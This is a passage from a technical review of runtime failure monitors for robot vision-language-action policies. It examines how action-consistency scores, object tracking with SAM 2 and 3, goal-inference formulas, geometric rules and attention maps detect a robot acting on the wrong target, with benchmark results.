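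In Close Box, STAC caught 65% of failures in a test meant to produce mostly steady ones, so the 12% is not a general detection rate for such failures. Steady failures evidently disturb the policy's later plans more in some tasks than in others.

### The same limitation in language-driven policies

Agia and colleagues tested diffusion policies trained for individual tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the idea that requires less computation to two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA. Its action chunk consistency score compares the chunk the policy has already generated with the previous one, so it needs no extra samples. The score divides the difference by the speed of the movement, because a small change of plan matters more during slow, precise work, and averages the result over time so that a single change of plan doesn't cause an alarm.

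This score did better than STAC on nearly all of Seligmann and colleagues' real-robot tasks. It worked best when the robot made fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. They combine it with a second score, which measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. They acknowledge that the combination can still miss failures in which both features and actions are consistent, such as when the policy ignores a language instruction.

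One of their real-robot tasks, Mixer, required the policy to use the instruction. The consistency score did well there, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 for π0.5 and 0.97 for X-VLA, where 1 is perfect. The area is higher when a monitor catches more failures with fewer false alarms, but random scores would get an area equal to the share of rollouts that failed. The results also combine all failures on the task, so they don't show that the score detected wrong targets.

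### Longer episodes can make a monitor look better

Simulators usually end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout continues until time runs out. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort the evaluation of a monitor. In 500 rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO tasks that involve spatial relations, successful rollouts had a median of 13 queries to the policy and failed ones had 28. The number of queries alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

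A check of the consistency between successive chunks also scored 1.000 when Li and colleagues used the whole rollout. Its score fell to 0.629 when they used only the first five queries, which every rollout reached. With only 14 failures, that score is compatible with guessing.

Repeating the test with an extra mug in the scene produced 51 failures in 500 rollouts. The AUROC over the first five queries was 0.524, and catching 80% of the failures would have meant false alarms on 84% of the successes. By around the twelfth query, the consistency check had become one of the better scores for separating failures from successes in the rollouts still running. The best two scores had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79.

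This matters for wrong targets because a rollout does not end when the robot lifts the blue cup instead of the red one the user asked for. The robot may keep moving until the time limit, and a running total such as STAC's can only grow meanwhile. The monitor may eventually raise an alarm, but only after the robot has lifted the wrong cup, and a simple timer might have done the same. Li and colleagues did not check whether other published monitors have this problem.

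They also tested a score that uses the instruction. At each query, they gave the policy four wordings of the same instruction and measured how much the resulting actions differed. In the test with the extra mug, this score had an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first query onward, before the consistency check became useful. The signal is weak, and four wordings take about three times as long to process as one. The score would also fail for a policy that ignores its instruction, because every wording would produce the same movement toward the wrong cup.

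### A learned action monitor

The strongest recent example of a learned action monitor is ActProbe. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, trained a small neural network to predict failure from two numbers for each action chunk. One is the mean squared difference between the parts of successive chunks that cover the same moments. The other is the size of the current chunk,

‖aₜ‖ = √(sum of the squares of all values in the chunk).

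A large value can indicate an oversized correction. The network also receives the elapsed time and an embedding, which is a numerical summary of the instruction. It learns from both successful and failed rollouts, whereas STAC needs only successful ones to set its threshold.

The argument about identical scores does not strictly apply to ActProbe, because it receives the instruction, but it still has little information to distinguish the two cups. If they stand equally far to the left and right, mirror-image reaches produce the same two numbers, because squaring removes the sign of each movement. The network can therefore infer from the embedding which cup the user wants, but it cannot check whether the arm is going there.

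The instruction does help ActProbe identify what is normal for a type of task. On tasks that involve opening doors and drawers, its AUROC early in the rollout was 0.830 with the correct instruction, 0.706 for a version without instructions, and 0.491 with an instruction from a different type of task. ActProbe might therefore detect when a robot performs a very different task from the one requested, such as placing a cup instead of opening a drawer. The experiment did not test this, because it changed the instruction given to the monitor, not the task the robot performed.

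Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe on tasks that were not in its training data. The table gives AUROCs based on the first quarter of each rollout. RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks. SAFE-MLP is a version of SAFE, a monitor that reads the policy's internal features, and STAC-Single is a version of STAC that uses one chunk per query.

| Policy and tasks | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
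|---|---|---|---|
| π0 on LIBERO | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.652 |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO | 0.738 | 0.679 | not applicable |
| GR00T on RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| π0.5 on RoboCasa | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.660 |

ActProbe had the highest AUROC in all four cases. Its advantage was less consistent on tasks from its training data, where SAFE-MLP did better with OpenVLA and with π0.5 on single-stage tasks. A version of ActProbe trained on GR00T also worked to some extent on π0.5 without retraining, with AUROCs between 0.581 and 0.702, so some signs of failure in the action chunks are common to different policies.

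Over whole rollouts, ActProbe's AUROC on unseen tasks was between 0.879 and 0.991 in three of these settings. Rollout length could account for part of this, especially since the network receives the elapsed time. The first-quarter figures are less exposed to this problem, but length could still affect them if the quarter is a fraction of each rollout's own length, because it would then be longer in failed rollouts than in successful ones.

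These AUROCs also combine all kinds of failure. If execution failures and wrong targets were equally common, a monitor that scored every execution failure above every success, but separated wrong targets from successes no better than chance, would reach an AUROC of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

On a real humanoid robot, ActProbe did much worse. Huang and colleagues used the version trained in simulation, without any data from the new robot, and counted it as right when it raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. It was right in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 5 of 12 attempts to pick up a milk carton. SAFE-MLP was right in 2 of the pear attempts and 3 of the milk carton attempts, and STAC-Single in 0 and 1. On each task, always raising an alarm would have been right in at least 6 of 12 attempts if half or more of them failed, and never raising one would have been right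 in at least 6 if half or more succeeded.

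## How can a monitor track which object the robot is acting on?

A monitor can distinguish a mistaken lift of the blue cup from a correct one if it knows which cup the user asked for, where that cup is and where the gripper is going. The usual way to get this information from a camera has four steps:

1. A detector finds the named object in the first image and draws a box around it.
2. A segmentation model turns the box into a mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to the object.
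3. A tracker follows the mask through the video.
4. The monitor compares the object's position with the gripper's, which it can compute from the joint angles or read from a second mask.

None of these steps uses the policy's network, so a policy that ignores the instruction does not affect them. The monitor can still fail if it loses the object or outlines the wrong one.

### Finding and following the object

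A common detector is Grounding DINO, which takes a phrase such as "red cup" and returns boxes with confidence scores. SAM 2, a model from Meta, can then outline and track the object. *Video Object Segmentation via SAM 2* (2024) explains that the model processes one frame at a time, predicting the object's mask from the current image, any box or click the user supplies, and stored memories of the object from earlier frames. It then adds each prediction to those memories.

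*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) combines the detector and the tracker in one model. Given a short noun phrase, it outlines every matching object and gives each one its own identity. If the scene contains two cups, a monitor can use the prompt "cup" to track both. A monitor that follows only the red cup can detect that the gripper is moving away from it, but it needs the other cup's position to determine where the gripper is going instead.

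SAM 3 also reduces false matches when the named object is absent. It estimates the probability that the object is anywhere in the image and multiplies this by each candidate's match probability. Suppose the user asks for a red cup and the table holds only a blue one. If the model estimates a 0.1 probability that a red cup is present, a blue cup with a match probability of 0.8 gets a final score of 0.08.

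Speed is no longer a major obstacle to tracking on good hardware. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) tracks up to 16 objects in one pass. For videos with a moderate number of objects, it processes 32 frames per second on one H100 data-centre GPU, compared with 16 for SAM 3.

SAM 3 accepts only short phrases, which is a more serious limit for wrong-target monitoring. Meta gives "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf" as an example of a prompt the model does not support. Policies often go for the wrong target when given this kind of instruction, as the BEHAVIOR-Spatial results showed. A multimodal language model can translate the instruction into simpler phrases and check the resulting masks, but the monitor then depends on that language model to understand the spatial description that the policy may have misunderstood.

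### How tracking fails

The most damaging error is a wrong match in the first image. Suppose the detector is given the phrase "red cup" but draws its box around the blue cup. The tracker may then follow the blue cup perfectly. The monitor will raise no alarm if the robot lifts the blue cup, because the gripper is at the tracked object, and it will raise a false alarm if the robot correctly lifts the red cup. With SAM 2, later frames are unlikely to correct the mistake, because all the stored memories show the blue cup.

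The tracker can also switch objects partway through. The gripper and arm tend to hide an object just as the robot grasps it, when identifying it matters most. If two similar cups are close together, the tracker may follow the wrong one once the view clears, and then store that cup in its memory.

SAM 3 reduces this risk by running its detector on every frame. It periodically replaces the tracker's mask with a confident new detection, and it suppresses tracks that the detections rarely confirm. This can help if the phrase distinguishes the objects, but it is less useful for the three identical white cups in Fang and colleagues' robot experiment, because all three match "white cup" equally well.

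Video-tracking researchers still treat these cases as hard. *MOSEv2* (2025) is a collection of test videos in which objects disappear and return, with an average of 13.6 similar-looking objects per target in the first frame. *OAMVOS* (2026), an entry in a tracking challenge on such videos, uses a version of SAM 3 with a memory designed to handle distractors and adds a rule for small objects that reappear. These videos are much harder than a table with two cups, so results on them do not show how often a robot monitor would lose its target.

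Even with a perfect mask, the gripper can overlap a cup that is 20 cm behind it in a single camera image. A monitor needs depth measurements, a second camera or a record of how the cup moves to tell whether the two are touching.

### Inferring the target from the movement

Before the gripper touches anything, the monitor has to infer the target from the path so far. Researchers in human-robot interaction developed a method for this while trying to make robots move so that a person watching could tell early what they were reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced the method, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a full derivation.

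The method assumes that the robot usually takes an efficient path, and that costlier paths are exponentially less likely. If the gripper started at S and is now at Q, the probability that it is heading for goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − C\*(Q→G)) / exp(−C\*(S→G)).

Here C is the cost of the path the gripper has taken, C\* is the cost of the cheapest possible path, and P(G) is how likely the goal was before the robot moved. The cost can simply be the length of the path, as in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026). If each centimetre costs 0.5, the formula becomes

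P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−0.5 × detour in cm),

where the detour is the distance travelled plus the distance remaining, minus the direct distance from the start.

Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0) cm, and two cups stand at (−10, 40) and (10, 40), each 41.2 cm away. The gripper moves straight towards the right cup, so its detour for that cup is zero and the cup's weight is 1. After 10 cm, it is 32.7 cm from the left cup, so its detour for that cup is 10 + 32.7 − 41.2 = 1.5 cm. The left cup's weight is therefore exp(−0.75), or about 0.47, and the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the right cup.

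| Distance travelled | Distance left to the left cup | Detour for the left cup | Weight of the left cup | Odds for the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 32.7 cm | 1.5 cm | 0.47 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 cm | 25.4 cm | 4.2 cm | 0.12 | 8 to 1 |
| 30 cm | 20.4 cm | 9.2 cm | 0.01 | 99 to 1 |

If the user asked for the left cup, the monitor could raise an alarm once the right cup's probability exceeds 95% (odds of 19 to 1). The probability would cross that threshold after the gripper had moved about 24 cm.

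These odds assume that both cups were equally likely at the start. If the robot goes for the requested cup 90% of the time, the wrong cup starts with odds of 1 to 9. After 20 cm, the odds for the wrong cup are 8 × 1/9 = 8/9, slightly less than even, so the monitor should wait for more evidence.

The odds also depend on the layout and the gripper's path. If the cups are only 8 cm apart, the same 20 cm of movement gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If the gripper goes straight up the middle before turning, the two detours are equal and the odds don't change until the turn. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how a straight path towards one of two adjacent targets is efficient but ambiguous, while an early curve makes the target clearer.

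The cost of 0.5 per centimetre is an assumption too. At 0.1 per centimetre, the odds in the main example would be only 1.5 to 1 after 20 cm. An operator would have to fit this number to the robot's real movements, and path length may not be the right cost. Dragan and Srinivasa asked people to draw the path they expected a character to take. For a simulated dot and a human, most people drew a straight line. For HERB, a two-armed robot, some drew straight lines and others curves. When the researchers asked five more people about HERB, each described a different path. A monitor needs a good model of how its own robot reaches for things, whether or not those movements match what people expect.

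The formula also divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If a policy reaches for a memorised place where nothing stands, as in the salad-dressing example from *LIBERO-PRO*, the formula would still give one cup a high probability if that cup happened to be closer to the robot's path than the others. The monitor can guard against this by checking the size of the detours. If they are large for every listed goal, the robot is probably not going to any of them.

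### Learning how objects normally move

Instead of assuming a cost, a monitor can learn from successful demonstrations how the arm and the objects move together in each task. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, built a monitor of this kind. The name stands for robot-conditioned normalizing flow. It receives three inputs:

- **Objects:** SAM 2 outlines the objects that matter for the task, and the monitor samples a grid of points inside each mask. It uses the points' positions in the image over the last 12 time steps.
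- **Robot:** The monitor reads the joint angles, the state of the gripper and the position and orientation of the hand.
- **Task:** Each of the ten training instructions has its own vector of 12 numbers. An optimisation program spreads these vectors as evenly as possible over a sphere, so that the tasks are easy to tell apart.

The task vector is a label and does not encode the meaning of the instruction's words. A new instruction has no vector, so an operator would need to collect demonstrations and retrain the monitor before using it on a new task.

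A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible functions that turns complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. If x is the set of object points, c is the robot's state and the task, and z is the result of the chain, then

log p(x | c) = log p(z | c) + Σ log |det Jᵢ|.

Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of step i. Its determinant measures how much that step stretches or squeezes the data, and the sum corrects for this. The monitor's score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x | c), which is high when the objects' positions are unusual for this task and arm position.

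As a simple example with a single number, suppose that at a certain moment in successful rollouts, a book's distance x from the edge of the table averages 30 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The function z = (x − 30)/2 turns this into a standard bell curve, and the score is z²/2 + 1.6. A book at 30 cm scores 1.6, while a book at 38 cm has z = 4 and scores 9.6. The score also depends on what the user asked for. If the instruction named a compartment for which the usual distance was 38 cm, the book at 38 cm would score 1.6.

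RC-NF learns functions like this one for many points at once, using 12 steps. Each step splits the time window in half and leaves the earlier half unchanged. A network uses that half, the robot's state and the task to compute a scale γ and a shift β for the later half:

new values = γ · old values + β.

The network can reverse the step by computing γ and β again from the earlier half, which is still there. It also treats all the objects' points as one shape, which changes when two objects approach each other, and separately uses the points' absolute positions.

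Each task has its own alarm threshold, which stays the same throughout the rollout. Zhou and colleagues take the mean score from one set of successful demonstrations, then measure how far the scores in a second set deviate from that mean. The threshold is the mean plus the (1 − α) quantile of these deviations, with α = 0.05 in their real-robot experiments. If the mean is 2 and 95% of the deviations are below 1.5, the threshold is 3.5.

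Processing one frame takes 86.7 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. SAM 2 accounts for 50 milliseconds of this and the flow for 30.

### The wrong-compartment test

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on LIBERO-Anomaly-10, a benchmark they made by disturbing the robot in ten long LIBERO tasks. In one kind of test, the gripper stays open when it should grasp. In another, the gripper loses friction and the object slips. The third kind produces wrong-target failures, in which the robot is told to put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy but moves towards the left, front or right compartment.

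The researchers labelled every moment before the disturbance as normal and every moment after it as abnormal, so the AUROC figures compare moments, not whole rollouts. FailDetect is an earlier monitor that reads image features and the robot's state. The VLMs received one image per second and rated the latest one from 0 (normal) to 10 (strongly abnormal).

| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Reported average |
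|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| FailDetect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |

The three VLMs detected the execution problems well but were close to guessing on the wrong compartment. RC-NF did best there, with an AUROC of 0.968. This difference is hard to see in the average because, judging by the figures, the three wrong compartments seem to count for only 3 of 23 cases. GPT-5 therefore averages 0.850 despite being no better than chance at detecting the wrong target.

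The VLM results are weak evidence about current models, since all three VLMs tested date from 2025. The prompt may also have hurt their performance, because it instructed them to assume that the objects' identity was correct and to focus on the quality of the robot's movements. The images were only 256 pixels wide.

The simulator gave RC-NF the box around each object at the start of each rollout, so the test leaves out the first-match errors described above. It also covers only one task, placing the book, with three wrong destinations. None of the tests covers a robot picking up the wrong object.

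Another reason to be cautious about the 0.968 is that the training data contained no demonstrations of the robot putting the book in the other compartments, so those movements were unfamiliar as well as wrong. A monitor could have detected them without knowing the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues removed the task vector, RC-NF still scored 0.814.

They therefore ran a second test, closer to the two-cups problem. They added the left, front and right placements to the training data as separate tasks, so that all four movements were familiar. RC-NF's performance hardly changed, but it fell to about 0.6 without the task vector, and FailDetect's fell to 0.5. The argument about identical scores implies these drops for a monitor that isn't given the task.

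RC-NF might also detect a robot that takes the wrong cup. If RC-NF's masks cover the red cup and the robot lifts the blue one, the red cup's points stay still while the arm moves away. The open-gripper test is similar, because the object also stays behind when it should move with the hand. RC-NF's AUROC on that test fell from 0.931 to 0.633 without the robot's state, so detection depended mostly on the relation between arm and object.

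Zhou and colleagues also ran RC-NF on a real arm that had to put a blue ball into an open drawer. RC-NF raised an alarm when the drawer closed unexpectedly, and when someone took the ball from the gripper and put it back on the table. In the second case, the π0 policy without the monitor continued towards the drawer with an empty gripper. These are individual examples, with no detection rate. On the real robot, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the first boxes, so an error in those boxes could have misled the monitor.

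### Checking the result with geometric rules

A monitor can also use explicit rules about where things should be. These rules don't require demonstrations of each new task, and an operator can see which condition failed. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to decide when a robot should correct itself.

Before the robot moves, GPT-4.1 splits the instruction into stages, such as grasping a shoe and then placing it, and specifies what to check at each stage. During the task, the monitor runs when the gripper closes or opens, and sometimes shortly before. SAM 3 outlines the gripper, the object and the destination, and Depth Anything 3 estimates how far away they are. The monitor combines the outlines and distances into a set of 3D points for each item.

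After a grasp, the robot has to try again if any of three conditions holds:

- The centre of the grasp is too far from the centre of the object: ‖p_grasp − p_object‖ > δ.
- The surfaces under the two fingers do not face in opposite directions: n₁ · n₂ ≥ 0, where n₁ and n₂ point straight out of the surface at each contact.
- The gripper has closed so far that it must be empty: w ≤ ε, where w is the gap between the fingers.

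After the robot places an object, the monitor measures the horizontal distance between the object and its destination, and requires another attempt if the distance is too large. The researchers set the distance limits from earlier rollouts. The same rules apply to every task that involves grasping or placing.

Suppose the user asks for the red cup, but the robot closes its gripper firmly on the blue cup 20 cm away. The second and third conditions are met because the grip is good. The first can reveal the mistake, but only if SAM 3's mask is on the red cup. If the mask is on the blue cup, all three conditions are met.

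Xiao and colleagues compared these rules with a GPT-4.1 judge on the same human-labelled observations. On average over five tasks, the rules were right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 71.4% of the time. Each check took 0.24 seconds with the rules and 3.40 seconds with GPT-4.1. The accuracy gap was largest when the robot handed a block from one arm to the other, where the rules were right 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the gap may be smaller with a current one.

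Over a wider set of 11 tasks, the rules were right 93.2% of the time, averaging about 95% on the seven simulated tasks and 90% on the four real-robot tasks. These figures are not balanced accuracies.

None of these figures measures how well CARE detects wrong objects. The accompanying benchmark includes failures such as missed grasps, inaccurate placements, tipped objects and accidental drops, but has no category for taking the wrong object. The wrong-cup example shows what the rules could catch in principle.

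Catching a failure also helps only if the policy can correct it. On five simulated tasks, adding the monitor and its corrective instructions raised π0's average success rate from 31.6% to 35.8%. Training the policy on corrections as well raised the rate to 54.8%.

### Keeping a record of each object

CARE's rules compare positions at particular moments. During a longer task, the robot may walk around, put objects down and lose sight of them, so the monitor also has to keep a record of which object is which. *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (Ren, Ge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with POT-VLA, a system for a walking humanoid robot.

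POT-VLA keeps a record for each object that has a role in the current step, such as the target, the destination or the supporting surface. The record contains the object's name, its 3D position and size, its distance from other things, whether the camera can see it, and how confident the system is. SAM 3 masks and a depth camera supply the measurements. The system updates the measurements after every action chunk, but each role stays attached to the same record.

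A program then checks the records against conditions for the current step. Each condition specifies a relation, the objects involved, a limit and how long the relation must hold. For example, the ball might have to be inside the basket for several checks in a row. The program reports whether the step is in progress, done, blocked, failed or uncertain.

The last of these is a sensible way to handle occlusion. If the arm hides the cup, the system keeps the record, marks it as uncertain and looks again. It does not assume that the grasp worked or give the role to another cup just because that one is visible.

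The records also go to the policy as an extra input, so POT-VLA improves the robot's behaviour as well as monitoring it. On eight kinds of real-world task, it succeeded in 71 of 80 trials, compared with 39 of 80 for the same type of policy without the records or the checks. A smaller experiment on four of the tasks separated the two effects:

| System | Successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| Neither records for the policy nor checks | 15 |
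| Checks only | 22 |
| Records for the policy only | 31 |
| Both | 34 |

Most of the gain came from giving the policy the objects' positions. The checks added seven successes when the policy lacked the positions and three when it had them. A difference of three in 40 trials could easily be due to chance. Ren and colleagues do not report detection or false-alarm rates for the checks.

The experiment also provides little evidence about wrong targets. In a test with extra objects that resembled the target or had a similar use, POT-VLA succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the ordinary policy in 8 of 10. The researchers attribute many of the ordinary policy's failures to position errors, such as misaligned cups, rather than to misunderstandings of the instruction. When the kind of object is in doubt, geometry may not be enough to identify it, and the system can optionally query a VLM.

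Ren and colleagues argue that the policy and the monitor should share the same records. If their records of the target's position differ, the robot may move on too early or handle the wrong object. But an error in a shared record affects both. If the record for "red cup" points to the blue cup, the policy receives the blue cup's position, the robot lifts it, and the check confirms that the robot is holding the target. The trial could even count as a success, because the researchers also used geometric conditions to judge success. A second detector that identifies the object independently could help the monitor catch this error.

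## Does the policy's attention show which object it is aiming at?

The policy's attention often shows which object it is aiming at, but not reliably. When a VLA plans a movement, its attention usually falls on the gripper and the object it is handling, and a monitor based on this caught 87% to 100% of failures in simulation. But a policy can attend to the right object while its arm goes to the wrong place.

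Attention comes from the policy's own network, so it could reveal the target before the arm has moved far enough for a tracker, which observes the scene from outside, to identify it. The monitor still needs outlines of the objects to match the parts of the image in an attention map to specific objects.

### What attention measures

A VLA divides each camera image into small square patches. The network contains many attention heads, which are units that decide how much information to take from each patch. If q is a vector that represents the action the policy is computing and kₚ is a vector that represents patch p, the head gives that patch the weight

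aₚ = exp(q · kₚ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(q · kᵣ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all patches. The weights add up to 1. If three patches have values of 2, 1 and 0 for q · k / √d, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head passes on a mixture of the patches' contents in those proportions.

A patch with a large weight may still have little effect on the predicted action, because later parts of the network may barely use what the head passes on. Some monitors therefore multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the action would change if the weight changed slightly. Suppose a patch of bare table has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1, while a patch on a bowl has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 1. The products are 0.05 for the table and 0.2 for the bowl, which become 0.2 and 0.8 when rescaled to add up to 1.

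### From patches to objects

*OGAM*, short for Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring, computes a gradient-weighted map of this kind each time the policy chooses an action. It then lays the outlines of the objects over the map. If aₚ is the attention on patch p and cₚₒ is the fraction of that patch that object o covers, the object's attention share is

sₒ = Σₚ aₚ · cₚₒ.

Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate". The table shows invented attention shares for a correct reach and for a reach towards a wine bottle.

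| | Bowl | Plate | Stove | Wine bottle | Gripper | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reach | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Reach for the wine bottle | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

OGAM reduces the shares to four numbers, or role channels, and takes the square root of each so that one large share does not dominate the comparison:

- **Named objects:** The bowl and plate together have 0.49 in the correct reach, which gives √0.49 = 0.7. In the wrong reach they have 0.09, which gives 0.3.
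- **Strongest competitor:** This is whichever other object has the largest share. It is the stove in the correct reach (√0.09 = 0.3) and the wine bottle in the wrong one (√0.49 = 0.7).
- **Remaining objects:** Both reaches give √0.04 = 0.2.
- **Gripper:** Both reaches give √0.16 = 0.4.

Because the channels describe roles, the monitor can compare a rollout involving a bowl with one involving a wine bottle. But it adds the named objects together. A robot that lifted the plate instead of the bowl, or put the bowl to the left of the plate instead of the right, could produce almost the same four numbers as a robot that did the task correctly.

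### Comparing attention with a successful rollout

OGAM keeps one successful rollout of each trained task as a reference. A language model rewrites each user request in a standard form, such as move(wine, wine rack), and rejects requests that are unsafe or impossible in the scene. OGAM then selects the reference with the same type of action and the most objects in common.

Two successful rollouts may go through the same phases at different speeds, so OGAM uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in one rollout to several moments in the other. Suppose the named-objects channel is 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 in the reference and 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 in the new rollout. Comparing them moment by moment gives a difference of 0.4 at the third moment. Time warping matches the extra 0.7 to the second moment of the reference, which removes the difference.

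Let c(i, j) be the sum of the absolute differences between the four channels at moment i of the rollout and moment j of the reference. In the wine-bottle example, it is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.8. The cheapest alignment up to those two moments costs

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}.

OGAM computes two scores from these costs. If k is the current moment and M is the length of the reference, they are

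on-track(k) = minⱼ D(k, j) / (k + j)

completion(k) = minᵢ D(i, M) / (i + M), with i no later than k.

The on-track score measures how much the rollout so far differs from the best-matching opening portion of the reference, and it rises when attention moves to the wrong object. The completion score stays high until the whole reference sequence has appeared in the rollout. If a robot freezes on its way to the bowl, its on-track score can stay low because time warping allows waiting, but its completion score stays high because it never finishes the sequence.

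The monitor takes each of its two scores and subtracts the average for successful rollouts of the same task at the same moment. It compares each difference with a limit of q · s(k), where s(k) is the standard deviation among those successes and q is a constant. If either difference stays above its limit for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot. It ignores the first two seconds, when attention is often unsettled, so it can't stop the robot before five seconds.

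To set q, the researchers left out each successful rollout in turn and found the smallest value of q that would have let it finish. OpenVLA had 63 successes, so for a 5% false-alarm target they took the 61st smallest of these values, 1.99. This resembles the conformal calibration described earlier but lacks its guarantee, because the same successes also supply the averages and standard deviations.

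### New instructions produce old tasks

The researchers first used LIBERO-Goal to test how policies respond to new requests. They combined the objects in the scene with phrases from the trained tasks, such as "put … on …", to make 234 possible instructions. They then chose a smaller set that still covered every pairing of action and object, action and destination, and object and destination. Removing three trained tasks left 87 instructions. A language model classed 24 as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous, and human reviewers agreed with it on 74 of the 87.

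None of the four policies (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and UniVLA) completed any of the 24 feasible instructions, although all four had completed each of the ten trained tasks.

OpenVLA performed or visibly attempted a trained task in 43 of the 87 rollouts, including 17 of the 24 feasible ones. When an instruction mentioned the plate, OpenVLA handled the bowl, as in the trained task "put the bowl on the plate". Chen, Hou and colleagues likewise found that changed instructions on LIBERO-Goal often trigger other trained tasks. The model also created an unrequested hazard in 13 rollouts. For example, when told to put the rack in the stove, it turned on the stove and left it unattended.

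These rollouts provide some direct evidence that attention indicates the target. OpenVLA approached or handled the most relevant named object in 23 of them. That object's median attention share early in the rollout was 0.26 in those 23 and 0.06 in the other rollouts. The share separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79. The researchers identified the 23 by how close the gripper came to the object, so the labels are approximate.

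*OGAM* also reports that the monitor rejected all 87 requests. This is little evidence of its accuracy, because there were no successes it could have wrongly rejected.

### How many failures the monitor catches

The main detection results come from easier instructions. The researchers reworded each of the ten trained tasks in 13 ways without changing its meaning, which gave 130 rollouts per policy, each with a 20-second time limit.

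| Policy | Failures caught | Successes stopped by mistake | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

In one OpenVLA rollout, the reference attention was on a bowl and a drawer. From the fourth second, the policy attended to a plate instead, and the monitor stopped the robot at 5.0 seconds. The monitor also raised some false alarms because attention moved from the gripper to the target about a second earlier than in the reference, which was harmless.

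In most of the 12 failures that the monitor missed, the policy's attention was on the right object. This suggests that OGAM is better suited to detecting wrong targets than poor grasps. However, the paper does not divide the 118 failures by kind, so OGAM's detection rate for wrong targets is unknown.

Rollout length may also have helped OGAM, as it can help action monitors, because the completion score stays high in a rollout that never finishes. The researchers did not compare OGAM with a simple timer.

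### Is it attention or the reference that does the work?

The researchers tested other signals with the same stopping rule and calibration. False-alarm rates stayed between 3% and 5%, so the detection rates are comparable.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| OGAM, on-track score only | 63% | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| OGAM, completion score only | 72% | 67% | 72% | 100% |
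| OGAM, named-objects channel only | 66% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| OGAM without time warping | 69% | 73% | 60% | 100% |
| Attention share of the named objects | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| Actions aligned with a reference | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency between action chunks | not available | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| Policy uncertainty | 15% | not available | 60% | 91% |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on failures | 73% | 100% | 80% | 82% |

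The share of attention on the named objects detected only 40% to 82% of failures when used alone. Much of OGAM's performance comes from comparing attention over time with attention in a successful rollout.

The same comparison also works well with actions. Aligning the robot's commands with those in a successful rollout caught 72% to 100% of failures. OGAM caught about ten more failures than this method with OpenVLA and one more with OpenVLA-OFT, but one fewer with UniVLA, so its advantage comes mainly from OpenVLA. Chunk consistency, which needs no reference movement, caught one more failure than OGAM with OpenVLA-OFT.

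These results are consistent with the argument that action monitors can miss wrong targets, because here the instruction determines which reference the monitor uses. The objects also stood in the same places in every rollout, so a robot reaching for the wrong object also reached to the wrong place. If someone swapped the bowl and the wine bottle, the reference movement for the bowl would lead to the bottle, while OGAM's object outlines would move with the objects. Attention should have a larger advantage in that situation, which the researchers did not test.

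### How far the results carry over

All the OGAM results come from a single set of ten simulated tasks. π0.5 had only 11 failures, and catching all 11 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72% at the 95% confidence level.

The simulator supplied perfect object outlines in the main tests. When Grounding DINO and SAM 2 supplied them instead, detection fell from 87% to 82% with OpenVLA and from 96% to 92% with UniVLA, and did not change with the other two policies. The simulator still supplied the gripper's outline. On images 256 pixels wide, the detector could not separate a cabinet's three drawers from its body, so it treated them as one object. A monitor using that outline could not detect from attention that the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

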